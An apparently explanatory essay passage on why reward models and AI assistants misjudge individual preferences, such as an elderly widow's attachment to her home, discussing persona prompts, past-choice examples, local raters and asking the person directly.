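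A correct average isn't enough if people differ. Suppose half of the tenants would pay $350 a month to stay on their street and the other half $50. A model that matches the average of $200 will advise everyone to accept a $120 rent increase, which is wrong for the half who would pay only $50. A reward model conditioned on the person could avoid this by scoring the same advice differently for different tenants. This addresses underweighting caused by pooling people's preferences, but the model must also pick the relevant facts out of a long profile, and Ghate and colleagues found that current models often fail to do this.

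Describing the user can also replace one error with a larger one. When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro that the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, it chose the cheapest room every time. When they described a business traveller whose company was paying, its choices implied a willingness to pay HK$17,106 a night for the harbour view, compared with HK$906 among business travellers in the human study. That prompt gave Gemini good reason to ignore the price, but describing the woman as "82, widowed, very attached to her home" might similarly lead it to dismiss the stairs.

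Relying on past choices is also risky. After seeing three examples in which the user took the more expensive room, the models valued club access at 6 to 10 times their original figures. A model that reacts this strongly could treat the woman's refusal to move at 70 as decisive when she is 82. To personalise its scores at all, a company would also have to hold details about her bereavement, health and daily habits. Ghate and colleagues point out that existing datasets from diverse raters don't specify the values behind each choice, so developers would probably need to collect more personal data than they do now.

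Developers could instead recruit local raters. They would know the street, so they could supply missing information, and they would have some stake in it, so their choices might give it more weight than a stranger's would. But it is hard to find enough of them. Dugstad and colleagues recruited by telephone as well as online, and their sample was still 59% male and far more educated than the municipality's population. Local raters also leave out people who have moved away or would like to move in. A reward model trained on the Norwegian answers would learn mostly to reject wind farms, which would entrench current residents' attachments and harm anyone who needs the electricity.

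### Asking the people concerned

When an assistant is helping one person, the easiest remedy is to ask them. A question such as "What would you miss most about the house?" helps when the assistant has general information about homes but doesn't use it, and the answer also supplies facts that no training data contain.

Developers who let a language model answer for people may get unreliable answers. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025), researchers had models predict individuals' choices in a survey about home energy. The best model was right 77% of the time on average, which the researchers judged too low for practical use. Attachment to a home is probably harder to predict, because it depends more on a person's history.

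Even after asking the woman, the assistant may give her answer too little weight. It can reduce this risk by also asking about the trade-off, for example how much warmer or cheaper the flat would have to be before she would consider it. If she finds the question offensive, as some of the Norwegians did, the assistant can set out what she would gain and lose and let her weigh them.

Answering these questions takes time and requires her to give up some privacy, since a useful answer may include how her husband died and who has a key to the house. The questions can also strengthen her attachment. If the assistant asks only what she would miss, she may spend the conversation listing reasons to stay, so it should also ask what she would be glad to leave behind.
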